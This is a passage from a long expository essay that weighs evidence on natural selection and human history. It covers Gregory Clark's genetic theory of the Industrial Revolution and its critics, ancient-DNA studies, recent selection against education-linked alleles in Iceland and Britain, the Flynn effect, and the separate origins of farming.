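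Couples who conceived soonest had more children, but couples who took somewhat longer had more descendants in later generations. An earlier version of the study, *Be Fruitful and Multiply?* (2014), followed the descendants for four generations. Preliminary results from British records for 1541 to 1871 suggested the same pattern.

This is good evidence that having as many children as possible was not the best way to leave descendants, at least in Quebec. But land there was plentiful and the population was growing fast, whereas the model assumes crowded conditions. Couples who conceived a few months later than their neighbours also did not necessarily want smaller families or care more about education. The study therefore supports the trade-off between the number of children and their prospects, but not the inherited preference that the model requires.

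## Could selection have caused the Industrial Revolution?

Even if richer people in England left more surviving children for several centuries, this could have helped cause the Industrial Revolution only if the rich also differed from the poor in some trait that children inherit, the trait had spread far enough by about 1760, and it mattered to industry. Clark's critics have challenged all three points.

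### Clark's move from culture to genes

In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark left open how the rich passed on their habits. He attributed England's lead to the "cultural, and potentially also genetic, diffusion" of successful people's values, including patience, hard work and ingenuity (quoted by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey in *You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me*, 2008). In a companion paper, he suggested that capitalism might owe its triumph as much to genes as to ideology.

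Clark has since put more weight on genes. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Gregory Clark working paper* (2021) describes a test on 402,000 English people who lived between 1750 and 2020. A simple genetic model predicted their social outcomes, except for wealth, better than parental investment and community influence did. In *Hereditarian Fallacies* (2025), he argues that the way status runs in English families fits direct genetic inheritance but not cultural transmission.

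This later work is about why relatives resemble each other. It does not measure whether any trait became more common before 1800, so someone could accept all of it and still reject the 2007 theory.

### What the reviewers objected to

The economist Samuel Bowles doubted that the traits Clark had in mind were closely related to people's earnings or to their parents' traits. In *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, Bowles (2007) collected modern evidence on both links. Fatalism, one measure of personality, has a correlation of about 0.2 with earnings and so accounts for 4 per cent of their variation. Impulsiveness, the measure closest to Clark's patience, had no significant effect on occupational status or hourly pay. Parents and children resemble each other little in personality, with an average correlation of 0.13. A parent passes on half of their genes, so if the resemblance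 is entirely genetic, heritability is twice that, or 0.26.

Bowles then calculated that a family's distinctive character fades quickly. With a heritability of 0.26, the correlation between a man and his great-grandson is only 0.03. McCloskey used this against Clark, arguing that exceptional families regress to the mean, so any effect of the rich having more children would fade within a few generations and could not have built up over centuries.

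This objection fails against a genetic version of the theory. A patient man's descendants become ordinary because they marry ordinary people, but his alleles don't disappear. They spread among more families, each of which becomes very slightly more patient. The breeder's equation accounts for this regression by multiplying by heritability. The gain that remains after each generation is permanent unless selection reverses.

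McCloskey's objection does apply to some cultural versions of Clark's theory. Suppose children take a quarter of their patience from their parents and the rest from something that never changes, such as the teaching of the Church. Most of each generation's gain is then lost in the next, and the total gain never exceeds about a third of one generation's selection differential. If children take the rest from their neighbours, who have themselves become more patient, the gain lasts. Clark's theory therefore needs either genetic inheritance or a culture in which families influence the whole community.

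But if families influence the whole community, people can copy successful habits even if the rich don't have more children. McCloskey thinks this happened. By the early eighteenth century, a young man who wanted to succeed in business could read Daniel Defoe or one of hundreds of handbooks. Her Norwegian ancestors were poor people on a fjord who learned to read in the sixteenth century because of the Protestant Reformation, and their descendants kept reading.

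She also complained that Clark had left out the most important calculations. He argued that the rich had more children and spread their values, which led to more work and ingenuity and finally to general prosperity. He had measured the first and last steps but not how much each step contributed to the next. For example, he attributed India's poverty largely to its workers' low productivity. Indian cotton mills used English machines and English managers but needed about twice as many workers, so he concluded that the workers' culture was responsible. McCloskey replied that a twofold difference is far too small to explain a gap in income of 20 to 30 times. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth (2008), in *Clark's intellectual Sudoku*, added that many Indian workers were badly undernourished, which can impair coordination and children's mental development.

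Voth mainly objected that Clark had drawn conclusions about the whole world from a few English counties between 1585 and 1638. He also doubted that the rich had a smaller reproductive advantage in Asia. Rich Chinese men often had concubines, partly to have more sons. Where richer men can have more wives, family size should rise more steeply with wealth than it did in Europe.

In *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history* (2008), Clark answered four reviewers, including McCloskey and Voth, and defended his picture of a world in which extra output had always led to a larger population. According to Clark, McCloskey accused him of reviving "discredited and dangerous social Darwinism". That complaint is about the theory's associations and has no bearing on whether it is true.

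Clark made his best counter-argument in a later exchange. McCloskey thinks modern growth began when the Dutch and then the British started to respect merchants and inventors and let them work freely. According to Cato Unbound's *I Too Was Once a Materialist* (2010), Clark objected that such attitudes had come and gone in many societies for thousands of years, so they could not explain why industrialisation happened only once and so recently. This is a fair point against McCloskey, but a similar one applies to Clark's theory. Bowles noted that the rich also had more surviving children in most other pre-industrial societies with records, and that wealth passed from parent to child at least as reliably among Kenyan cattle herders and Swedish landowners as in England.

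### Status among distant cousins

Clark's most detailed evidence for genes comes from *The inheritance of social status* (2023), which covers 422,374 English people with rare surnames, born between 1600 and 2022. He compared the status of relatives as distant as fourth cousins, who share a great-great-great-grandparent. His measures of status included occupation, literacy, higher education and home value.

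For men born between 1780 and 1859, the correlation in occupational status was 0.58 for brothers, 0.43 for first cousins, 0.27 for second cousins and 0.07 for fourth cousins. On all his measures, the correlation fell to about 79 per cent of its previous value with each step in the family tree. Clark compared this pattern with a formula that the geneticist R. A. Fisher worked out in 1918:

correlation = h² × ((1 + m)/2)ⁿ

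Here n is the number of steps (three for first cousins and nine for fourth cousins), and m is the genetic correlation between husbands and wives. If couples match at random, m is zero and the correlation between relatives halves at each step. With a heritability of 0.7, fourth cousins would correlate at 0.001. For the correlation to fall to 79 per cent of its previous value at each step, m has to be 0.57. Fourth cousins would then correlate at about 0.08, close to what Clark found.

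The formula does not require genes, though. The correlations between relatives would fall in the same way if children learned their outlook equally from both parents and people tended to marry someone with a similar outlook. Clark accepts this, writing in the paper that there is "no proof here" that genes cause social status.

He offered two tests to separate genetic from social explanations. Mothers and fathers predicted a child's status about equally well, except for wealth, as expected if genes were responsible. Sons who lost their fathers before age 14 also resembled them almost as much as other sons resembled theirs. A dead father cannot teach his trade, so the second test counts against status being passed on through teaching. But he may have left money, a house, a respected name and brothers who could find the boy a place, and the test does not rule out these kinds of social inheritance.

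In *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Clark's data and found that family wealth could produce the same pattern. The more closely two men were related, the more similar their fathers' wealth was. Across kinds of relative, this similarity in wealth correlated at 0.91 with similarity in occupational status. They conclude that Clark's "heritability" measures everything families pass on, including money, connections and knowledge.

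They also found that Clark had used the same people many times. The fourth-cousin correlation in occupational status came from 17,382 pairs but only 1,878 individuals. When they used one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins rose sharply. The straight-line decline Clark reported may therefore be partly due to how he counted.

The two sides also disagree about whether social mobility has changed. Clark says it has not, because the decline at each step in the family tree stayed at 79 per cent. Benning and colleagues reply that the usual measure, the correlation between parents and children, generally fell. In Clark's results for higher education, it fell from 0.54 for men born between 1780 and 1859 to 0.37 for those born between 1860 and 1919. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring and colleagues, 2025) also finds that mobility rose with the Industrial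 Revolution, especially among families in the north and in manufacturing.

Studies designed to separate genes from upbringing suggest that genes play some role in passing on status today. *Social origins and socioeconomic outcomes* (Van Hootegem, 2025) compares adoptive families and the children of twins in Norway, and attributes only a fifth of the explained transmission of status to purely social causes. In Britain, *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* attributes up to 38 per cent of the correlation between fathers' and children's occupational status to common genetic variants, and the rest to other factors, possibly including rare variants. Both countries have free schools. The genetic share was probably smaller in 1700, when a boy's education depended on what his father could pay.

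### Was there time?

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how much selection could have changed a trait in the 20 generations from about 1220 to 1800. Suppose people one SD richer than average had 20 per cent more surviving children than average. The average parent was then 0.2 SD richer than the average person. If a useful trait correlated with wealth at 0.3, the average parent had 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD more of it. With a heritability of 0.5, the trait rose by 0.03 SD per generation.

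| | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra surviving children per SD of wealth | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between the trait and wealth | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Heritability (h²) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rise per generation | 0.03 SD | 0.006 SD |
| Rise over 20 generations | 0.6 SD | 0.12 SD |

If the trait were intelligence, the high case would mean a change of 9 IQ points and the low case about 2. Selection therefore had time to produce a noticeable change, but the change could also have been too small for anyone to notice.

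Only the first input comes from historical records, and 20 per cent is close to the largest value they support. In the wills Clark studied, the richest men had about four surviving children and the poorest about two. If these groups were three SD apart in wealth, each SD went with about 20 per cent more surviving children. In the parish registers, the advantage looks closer to 10 per cent and seems to have ended around 1700. With those figures, the high case falls to 0.25 SD and the low case to 0.05 SD. If enough daughters of the rich never married, the true figure could be close to zero.

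Nobody has measured the correlation between wealth and any mental trait in medieval or Tudor England. The high case is close to a modern estimate of 0.27 for the correlation between parents' income and IQ, which Collins quotes in *Income and IQ*. The low case is closer to Bowles's figures for personality. But people got rich in different ways then. McCloskey notes that a leading London merchant in 1400 spent much of his effort protecting a monopoly on wool, and that other men got their money from Henry VIII, who had taken it from the monasteries. The traits that helped these men get rich may not have helped much with cotton spinning.

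Heritability is just as uncertain. The calculation also assumes that wealth correlates as strongly with the genetic part of the trait as with the non-genetic part. If rich families hired tutors, their sons would have been both wealthier and better at arithmetic without any genetic difference, and that part of the correlation would contribute nothing to selection.

The rise of literacy shows that other causes can work much faster than selection. McCloskey gives Clark's figures for literacy among English men as perhaps 30 per cent in 1580 and 60 per cent in the 1750s. If reading had depended only on passing a fixed threshold on some normally distributed ability, average ability would have had to rise by 0.78 SD in six generations, or 0.13 SD per generation, more than four times the rate in the high case. Literacy was plainly useful in an industrial economy, and schools, cheap books and Protestantism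 must have caused most of its rise.

### Skeletons from medieval and later graves

DNA from people who died between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century could test Clark's theory directly. Davide Piffer and Gregory Connor have tried this. Piffer also worked on the comparison of medieval and modern Europeans discussed earlier. The anthropologist Peter Frost, who supports the theory, writes in *Cognitive evolution in Western Europe* that the first version of their study appeared in June 2025 and used 269 genomes from the area around Cambridge. The score for schooling changed little at first, then rose from the 1300s onwards.

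The latest version, *Genomic Evidence for Clark's Theory of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), uses 600 samples from Belgium, Denmark, England, Germany and the Netherlands, from the eighth to the nineteenth century. Piffer and Connor calculated a polygenic score for schooling and found a statistically significant increase over time. Frost reports no clear change until about 1350, then a steady rise of a little over 0.75 standard deviations by 1850. Piffer suggests that the Black Death started the rise by making labour scarce and rewarding people who could take advantage of new opportunities in trade and skilled work.

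The result is the only direct genetic support for Clark's theory, but the rise is suspiciously large. In the high case, a score that correlates with the trait at 0.28, as in the earlier example, should rise by only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.017 SD per generation. That adds up to 0.3 SD over the 17 generations from 1350 to 1850, less than half of what Piffer and Connor found. To produce the whole rise, the score itself would have to correlate with wealth at about 0.22, and the rich would have to keep their full reproductive advantage until 1850, though the registers suggest they had lost it long before then.

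Differences between the people in the graves could account for some of the rise. A changing mix of countries could look like selection, as in Piffer's earlier comparison. The Cambridge sample largely avoids that problem, which makes its similar result more interesting. But a market town with a university attracts newcomers, and a parish churchyard may hold people of a different class from those in a monastery's. Frost argues that the remains of the elite survive better, which would inflate the early scores and hide part of the rise. That is possible, but researchers would have to check each burial.

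Frost also treats the score as a measure of intelligence when he writes that the top 1 per cent in 1850 were smarter than the top 0.1 per cent in 700. Piffer (2025) was more careful in his review of a related paper, in which Connor had equated a difference of one SD in scores with one SD in IQ. Piffer wrote that he had used similar simplifications himself but knew of no formal model for converting scores into differences between populations.

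That related paper, *Genomic Testing of Clark's Theory of the British Industrial Revolution* (2025), used simulations to test whether a study of this kind could detect the expected change. Connor withdrew it because of an error in its statistical analysis, which does not affect the skeleton data. Its question was still a good one. In another review, the statistician Andreas Futschik (2025) pointed out that errors in the dates of death make the change harder to detect. With 600 genomes divided equally between early and late burials, the standard error of the difference in average scores is about 0.08 SD. A rise of 0.3 SD would be easy to see, but such a sample could easily miss the low case's rise of 0.1 SD, even if everyone had the same ancestry.

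Akbari and colleagues found almost no selection on the schooling and test-score alleles across West Eurasia in the last 2,000 years. This is good evidence against a long, steady rise throughout the region. At 0.017 SD per generation, scores would have risen by 1.2 SD in 2,000 years, a change they could hardly have missed. But we can infer very little from their result about England alone. Suppose one in twenty of the skeletons from this period came from England after 1250. Even if scores there had risen by 0.3 SD, the sample average would have changed by at most 0.015 SD.

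Clark's supporters can therefore reply that the selection happened only in England and so didn't show up in the regional result. But then the theory depends on England having been unusual, and the evidence for that is poor. If the rich out-reproduced the poor in most farming societies, as Bowles thinks, selection should have raised these scores in much of the region, and Akbari's team should have seen it.

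### Why Britain, and why after 1760?

A slow genetic change also fits the timing of industrialisation badly. Bowles asked why, if useful values had been spreading since the thirteenth century, the economy had not gradually accelerated from then on. He also asked why the equally commercial Netherlands had not industrialised first. The rise that Piffer and Connor report makes the second question harder to answer, because their sample includes the Dutch.

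One could reply that inventions come from exceptional people, whose numbers grow faster than the average does. In the high case, a rise of 0.6 SD would increase the share of people more than three SD above the original average from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 120, a sixfold increase that could matter a great deal for invention. In the low case, the share rises by only about half. But even the sixfold increase is gradual, at roughly 10 per cent per generation, so it would not produce a sudden change in the 1760s unless something else made the growing number of talented people much more productive.

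Historians have proposed several other causes, most of which could act within decades:

- **Wages and coal.** The economic historian Robert Allen, another of Clark's reviewers in 2008, argues that British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap. Machines that saved labour and burned coal were therefore profitable in Britain before they were profitable elsewhere. This explains the location well, though historians dispute how high British wages really were.
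- **Institutions.** After 1688 Parliament limited what the Crown could do, which made property safer and investment more attractive. Clark took England's low interest rates as a sign that its people had become more patient, but the reviewer in Manhattan Institute's *The Wealth Of One Nation* thinks they more likely reflected better legal protection for lenders. Clark is right that other countries also had secure property, so institutions alone cannot explain why Britain came first.
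- **Useful knowledge.** On this view, scholars and skilled craftsmen began to work together and to share what they learned. Voth, in *Culture and the Great Escape*, contrasts this with a harsher account, in which factory discipline, clocks and mass schooling forced people into industrial habits. Neither account requires any genetic change.

The Manhattan Institute's reviewer thinks Britain needed large markets, sound institutions and educated people to industrialize, and was then lucky that a few inventors improved the wool industry and learned from one another. This explanation is untidy but seems more plausible than a single cause. Selection could have contributed by making some useful trait more common, though nobody has shown that it did. Coal prices and technical knowledge explain much better than selection does why people built steam engines in eighteenth-century Britain and not in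 the Netherlands a century earlier.

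## Which way has selection run in the last hundred years?

Researchers have DNA, school records, test scores and family sizes for people born in the twentieth century, whereas they cannot test the mental abilities of Tudor merchants. In Iceland, Britain and the United States, people with more of the alleles linked to more schooling have had slightly fewer children. Selection has therefore recently worked against alleles that it favoured in prehistory, even as schooling and test scores rose.

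### Iceland

Iceland has a genealogy that covers nearly everyone born there since 1910. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) combined this genealogy with DNA from 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score for schooling, using a GWAS of about 279,000 people that excluded Icelanders. The score accounted for 3.7 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' schooling.

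Women averaged 2.84 children, and those one SD above average on the score had 0.084 (3 per cent) fewer. For men the difference was 2 per cent. Mothers and fathers each supply half of the next generation's genes, so the average score should fall by the mean of the two effects, about 0.025 SD per generation.

High scorers also had their first child later, by about seven months for each additional SD in women and five months in men. In a growing population, later births further reduce their share of descendants. If every couple has 2.8 children, each family line grows 1.4-fold per generation. Over a century, a line whose members have children at 25 goes through four generations and grows 3.8-fold, while one whose members have them at 33 goes through three and grows 2.7-fold. Allowing for later births, the team calculated that the score should fall by 0.0104 SD per decade.

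Kong and colleagues then checked this calculation against the scores of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. The average fell by 0.018 SD per decade, but that figure is too high. The team began collecting DNA in 1998, and people with higher scores tend to live longer, so many low scorers from the oldest cohorts had died before they could be sampled. Among people born since 1940, few of whom had died, the fall was 0.012 SD per decade, which agrees with the calculation within its margin of error. They settled on 0.01 SD per decade.

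Nearly all the difference in family size comes from births to young parents. If we ignore children born to women of 21 or younger and men of 22 or younger, the score has no relation to the number of children. High-scoring women had fewer children than other women before 30 and more after. The later births made up for the shortfall between 22 and 30, but not for the one before 22. Among mothers who started at the same age, the score was not significantly related to family size (P = 0.17).

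Time spent studying explains only part of why high scorers start having children late. Among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those one SD higher on the score still had 0.079 fewer children. Men with more schooling had slightly more children once the team allowed for the score, while men with higher scores had fewer. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards. David Reich guessed that selection had favoured a similar tendency in prehistory, so if both are right, the direction of selection has since reversed.

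### Britain, America and the cost of time

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), Beauchamp studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Selection favoured less schooling in both sexes, equivalent to about six weeks less education per generation. Beauchamp warned against projecting this beyond one generation.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people in the UK Biobank. Its volunteers are not typical of Britain, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteer, which raised their estimates of selection by 48 per cent on average. People one SD higher on the schooling score had about 3 per cent fewer children, which lowers the average score by 0.03 SD per generation,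 much as in Iceland. The average score for cognitive ability falls by 0.014 SD. The volunteers' numbers of siblings suggested a similar pattern of selection among their parents.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this by the cost of time. Suppose a child takes 500 hours a year that a parent could have spent at work. That costs a parent on £15 an hour £7,500 a year and a parent on £60 an hour £30,000. But the second parent can also afford more children. Economists call the first influence the substitution effect and the second the income effect, and either could be stronger. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, the number of children a person wants is:

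N = (1/b) × [1 − (b/a)^(1/σ) × W^((1−σ)/σ)]

Here W is the wage, b is the share of a person's time that each child takes, a is how much the person wants children, and σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When σ is 1, the two effects cancel and the wage makes no difference. When σ is between 0.5 and 1, better-paid people want fewer children, but each further rise in pay reduces the number by less. With b = 0.25, a = 0.4 and σ = 0.7, someone with a wage of 1 wants 2.0 children, falling to 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 at wages of 2, 3 and 4. Real differences are much smaller, but the model predicts that selection is strongest among people with low earnings and among single parents, for whom a child takes more time.

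The British data fit these predictions well. Of the 33 scores, those that correlated with higher earnings in a person's first job tended to correlate with having fewer children. Selection was stronger among people with low incomes, little schooling or no partner, and it reversed direction among women who had their first child at 22 or later. Selection against the schooling alleles was strongest among the poor, which widened the genetic differences between income groups. The correlation between children's schooling scores and household income was 0.16, and would have been 0.14 if everyone had had the same number of children.

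The theory did less well in America. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) used the same national survey as Beauchamp, with 8,827 white participants and 68 scores. It used numbers of siblings and grandchildren to extend the study to three generations, and selection ran in the same direction in all three. Selection was stronger among poorer and unmarried people, as the theory predicted, but not clearly stronger among younger parents or people with less schooling. Hugh-Jones and Edwards point out that any theory in which education reduces family size would predict the main result. But their data weaken one rival explanation, that welfare payments encouraged poorer people to have children, because the pattern predates the large American welfare programmes of the 1960s.

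There is also some doubt about whether the alleles themselves affect family size. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared brothers and sisters in 17,161 British families, the links between scores and numbers of children were about 70 per cent weaker, and none was statistically significant. The score still fell, because an allele that is more common in families with few children becomes rarer whether or not it makes those families small. But since the score also reflects family background, the alleles that became rarer probably mattered less for schooling than the score implies.

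The pattern also differs between men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on schooling itself ran in opposite directions in the two sexes, and cites similar findings from Norway, Finland and Sweden. It also cites a Wisconsin study in which men and women with more schooling had fewer children, but a genetic tendency towards schooling reduced family size only in men. In Iceland, the genetic effect was larger in women. The Icelandic rate may therefore not hold everywhere.

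### A fast rate and a small total

Akbari and colleagues note that recent selection in Iceland is the opposite of the long-term trend they found in ancient DNA. It is also much faster:

| Schooling score | Change per century |
|---|---|
| West Eurasia, averaged over 10,000 years | +0.006 SD |
| Iceland, people born 1910–1990 | −0.10 SD |
| Britain, at 29 years per generation | −0.10 SD |

The Icelandic rate is about 16 times the ancient one, though the comparison is rough because the studies built their scores from different data. The ancient rate is also an average over periods of faster and slower change. Dwarkesh Patel says in an introduction to the Reich interview that most of the rise in the test-score alleles came between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. Even if the whole rise in the schooling score came in those twenty centuries, the rate would have been 0.03 SD per century, less than a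 third of the modern rate.

But a century contains fewer than four generations, so the total change is small. After a fall of 0.1 SD, someone with the old average score would be at the 54th percentile of the new population. In the earlier example, where the average person carries 10,000 favourable copies, a fall of 0.1 SD is a loss of about seven. The ancient trend was far slower but added up to 0.63 SD over about 345 generations. At the Icelandic rate, selection would take about 630 years to undo it.

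The modern rate may not last that long. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui studied people born before 1970, and cite evidence that the link between education and family size may have changed since. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* treats social competition as a source of selection that can favour different traits at different times. Genes that help people succeed spread only if successful people have more surviving children, as richer English couples did around 1600.

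Selection has also changed direction on several other traits. Alleles linked to body fat and smoking became rarer in prehistory but have been becoming more common in modern Britain. This fits Reich's idea of a single tendency behind all these traits. The alleles linked to schizophrenia fit less well, because they became rarer in prehistory and have continued to do so in Iceland, by about 0.008 SD per decade.

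Among 1,577 Icelanders who took an intelligence test, each extra SD on the schooling score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. If the score fell by 0.01 SD per decade, average IQ would therefore fall by 0.038 points per decade, or about 0.4 points in a century.

Kong and colleagues also gave a much larger estimate. Their score explains only 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling, but they assumed that all the relevant alleles together explain 30 per cent. If selection acted on the rest in the same way, the loss would be eight times as large, at 0.3 IQ points per decade, or 3 per century. The estimate of 20 IQ points for the ancient rise came from the same kind of calculation.

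They had some evidence for the method. A weaker score, which explained 2.52 per cent of the variation, fell more slowly than the main one by the amount they expected. But that does not show that the method still works when extrapolating from 3.74 to 30 per cent. Hugh-Jones and Edwards made a related correction for Americans and got a loss of about 0.6 points per generation, which they said "can only be considered a guess".

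### The Flynn effect

While these alleles were becoming rarer, test scores were rising. This rise is known as the Flynn effect. Kong and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found a gain of 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade. This rate is ten times their larger estimate of the genetic loss and about 80 times the smaller one. Schooling also increased. According to ZME Science, Kari Stefansson, who worked on the Icelandic study, said that "we control the environment in which these genetic factors play out", meaning the education system.

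In some countries scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. Some researchers suspected that less able parents had been having more children all along, and that better schools, food and health care had hidden the genetic decline until their benefits ran out. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). They used scores from a military service test taken by nearly all Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975, then fell for those born later.

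Their test compared brothers. Suppose less able couples have more children, so that the average genetic potential of newborns falls. Two full brothers born ten years apart still get their genes from the same parents, so the younger brother's genes are, on average, no worse. A genetic decline would therefore show up between families but not between brothers. If younger brothers score lower than older ones by more than the usual effect of birth order, the conditions they grew up in must have changed.

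Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall in scores among brothers. In a plain-language summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), they explain that their simplest comparison showed a much smaller decline within families than between them. The two trends matched fully only after they studied families whose first two children were boys and corrected for three things. Brothers of very high or low scorers tend to be closer to average, the effect of birth order can change over time, and more men had no score in later years. The men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages hid part of the decline.

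The exact match depends on these corrections, but even the simplest comparison showed scores rising and then falling between brothers, which selection cannot explain. The method also rules out any other cause that differs only between families. It does not identify what changed, which could be schooling, how children spend their time or something else that affects brothers differently.

The Norwegian result is consistent with the Icelandic one. Even Kong's larger estimate would lower scores by only about half a point between men born in 1975 and men born in 1991, and the corrections could easily hide a drop that small. Bratsberg and Rogeberg add that Norwegian men with higher test scores had more children, but that doesn't settle which way selection ran on the alleles. In Iceland, men with more schooling also had slightly more children, even though men with more of the schooling alleles had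 fewer.

Changes in people's surroundings can alter test scores much faster than selection does. The Flynn effect raised scores by 3 points per decade, or 9 points in thirty years, while selection would have lowered them by 3 points in a century by the larger estimate. Environmental effects close to that size in prehistory could easily have outweighed the slow rise in alleles associated with higher test scores.

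## Does history show large gains in power with biologically fixed minds?

Human power has grown even more dramatically than test scores. A few million people once lived by hunting and gathering. Their eight billion descendants have built cities, power stations and spacecraft, and many writers, including several who write about artificial intelligence (AI), think they did so with essentially the same brains. "The same" could mean at least three things:

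1. No genetic change relevant to the mind took place.
2. Any such change was far too small to explain the growth in power.
3. People's wants did not change, whatever happened to their abilities.

The claim that nothing relevant changed is the hardest to defend. Alleles now linked to schooling and test scores probably became more common in West Eurasia, though nobody knows what they did for the people who carried them. But this doesn't show whether the change was big enough to matter to history, or whether it affected what people want.

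### How large were the gains?

The estimates below are rough, especially those for 10,000 BC. A gigajoule is the energy in about 30 litres of petrol.

| | 10,000 BC | 1800 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | about 4 million | about 1 billion | about 8.2 billion |
| Energy use per person per year | about 7 gigajoules, mostly food and firewood | about 20 gigajoules | about 80 gigajoules |
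| Output per person (1800 = 1) | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | about 15 |

*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010), a summary of Cochran and Harpending's book, puts the number of modern humans 60,000 years ago at a quarter of a million. If that is right, the population doubled about every 12,000 years before farming, every 1,500 years between the first farms and 1800, and every 75 years since. On these figures, the growth rate rose about eightfold with farming. *Dream Presentation* (Do the Math, 2026), which regards this increase as a step towards ecological disaster, estimates that it was about tenfold.

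Before 1800, extra output mostly supported more people, so total output grew roughly in line with population, by a factor of 250, or eight doublings. Since 1800 it has grown by another factor of about 120, or seven doublings.

Suppose that a rise of one SD in average ability doubles a society's output. This is generous, since among workers in one country an extra SD goes with perhaps 10 to 20 per cent higher pay, though a whole society may gain more from ability than individuals do. Genetic change would then explain 1.3 of these fifteen doublings under the largest of the earlier conversions of the ancient DNA results (20 IQ points), and a fifth of one under the smallest (3 points).

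Genes can explain even less of the growth since 1800, because fewer than eight generations have passed. Selection at 0.03 SD per generation, the high-end figure for pre-industrial England, would have added about a quarter of an SD. But the alleles linked to schooling have recently been getting rarer.

Reich told Dwarkesh Patel about a 2014 study that illustrates how little selection can do in a few generations, even after a violent change in people's lives. He and his colleagues examined the DNA of about 30,000 African Americans, whose ancestry averages about 80 per cent West African and 20 per cent European. If slavery and a new continent had strongly favoured an African or a European allele, the ancestry proportions near that allele should differ from the average. The team found nowhere in the genome where they did. Reich explained that even an allele with a 2 per cent advantage would change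 by only about 10 per cent in five generations, too little to detect.

We can therefore be fairly confident that genetic change was too small to explain the growth since 1800. Growth before 1800 is harder to judge, because a small genetic change might have been necessary before any society could farm, form a state or industrialise. One way to test this is to look at populations that took these steps separately.

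### Farming and states in separate populations

Farming began independently in several parts of the world. Archaeologists dispute many of the dates, but the order of events is fairly clear.

| Region | Early crops | Farming begins | First states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near East | wheat, barley | 10,000–9000 BC | before 3000 BC |
| China | millet, rice | around 7000 BC | around 1900 BC |
| Mexico | squash, maize | around 7000 BC | around 300 BC |
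| Andes | squash, potatoes, quinoa | by 6000 BC | around AD 100 |
| New Guinea | taro, bananas | around 5000 BC | none before colonial rule |

According to Reich, almost everyone alive descends mainly from a population that lived around 70,000 years ago. Its descendants had reached New Guinea by about 40,000 years ago and the Americas by about 15,000 years ago. None of them farmed until the last 12,000 years, when people in all these places took it up. Reich infers that the common ancestors already had the mental abilities for farming and building states, tens of thousands of years before their descendants did either.

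A mutation that first appeared among Near Eastern farmers cannot explain this, because it could not have reached Mexico or New Guinea in time. It is also unlikely that each population separately evolved the necessary intelligence at about the same time. If people in the Near East, China, the Americas and New Guinea each crossed some genetic threshold at a random time in the last 50,000 years, the chance that all four did so in the last 12,000 would be (12/50)⁴, or about 1 in 300.

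A shared cause is much more plausible, and the end of the Ice Age is the obvious candidate. Climate scientists have told Reich that the last 12,000 years have been unusually stable and warm. Patel was surprised that a change of climate could have had the same result in such different environments and with such different crops. But some changes were the same everywhere. Carbon dioxide in the air, for instance, rose by about 40 per cent as the ice retreated, which helped plants grow on every continent.

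The climate explanation is incomplete, because the world was also warm around 125,000 years ago, when people who looked much like us already lived in Africa, yet nobody farmed. The climate may have been less stable then, or people may have changed since, through their genes or their culture. The separate origins of farming therefore suggest that the necessary abilities existed before these populations split, but not that they existed 125,000 years ago.

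The rise of states is weaker evidence than the rise of farming that people can gain a lot of power while their minds stay biologically fixed. In the Near East, at least 6,000 years, or some 200 generations, passed between the first farms and the first states. Ancient DNA shows similar selection at both ends of Eurasia over the last ten thousand years, so farmers in separate regions could have changed in parallel before any of them formed a state, though no one has shown that they had to change to do so.

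### Industry within a few generations

Industry has spread much faster than genes can. Japan's output per person was about a quarter of Britain's in 1870 and nearly equal to it by the mid-1970s, fewer than four generations later. South Korea was poor in 1960, but its output per person has since grown roughly twentyfold, in little more than two generations, and is now close to Britain's. China's has grown between tenfold and thirtyfold since 1978, depending on the estimate.

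Even if each extra SD of ability doubled output, average ability in South Korea would have had to rise by more than four SD, or about 65 IQ points, to explain its growth. Over two generations, that would be about seventy times the rate in the high case for England. North and South Koreans have the same ancestry and lived in one country until 1945, yet the South is now perhaps twenty to thirty times richer per person.

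Genes therefore did not determine when these countries industrialised, but they could still have mattered earlier. Japan, Korea and China had farmed for thousands of years and had large states and long traditions of scholarship, so someone who agrees with Cochran and Harpending could say that selection had already prepared their people for industry. These countries also copied industrial technology that already existed, which is easier than inventing it.

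The ideal test would be to give people from 8000 BC schools and machines. The nearest evidence comes from living people whose ancestors hunted and gathered until recently. Reich mentions the Khoisan of southern Africa and the rainforest hunter-gatherers of central Africa, who get much of their ancestry from groups that separated from other people's ancestors some 200,000 years ago. He told Patel that people from these groups go to college and do everything else other people do. This evidence concerns what people can learn to do, not their average scores, but it makes it hard to believe that modern life requires some mental ability that only farmers evolved.

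### What could genetic change have added?

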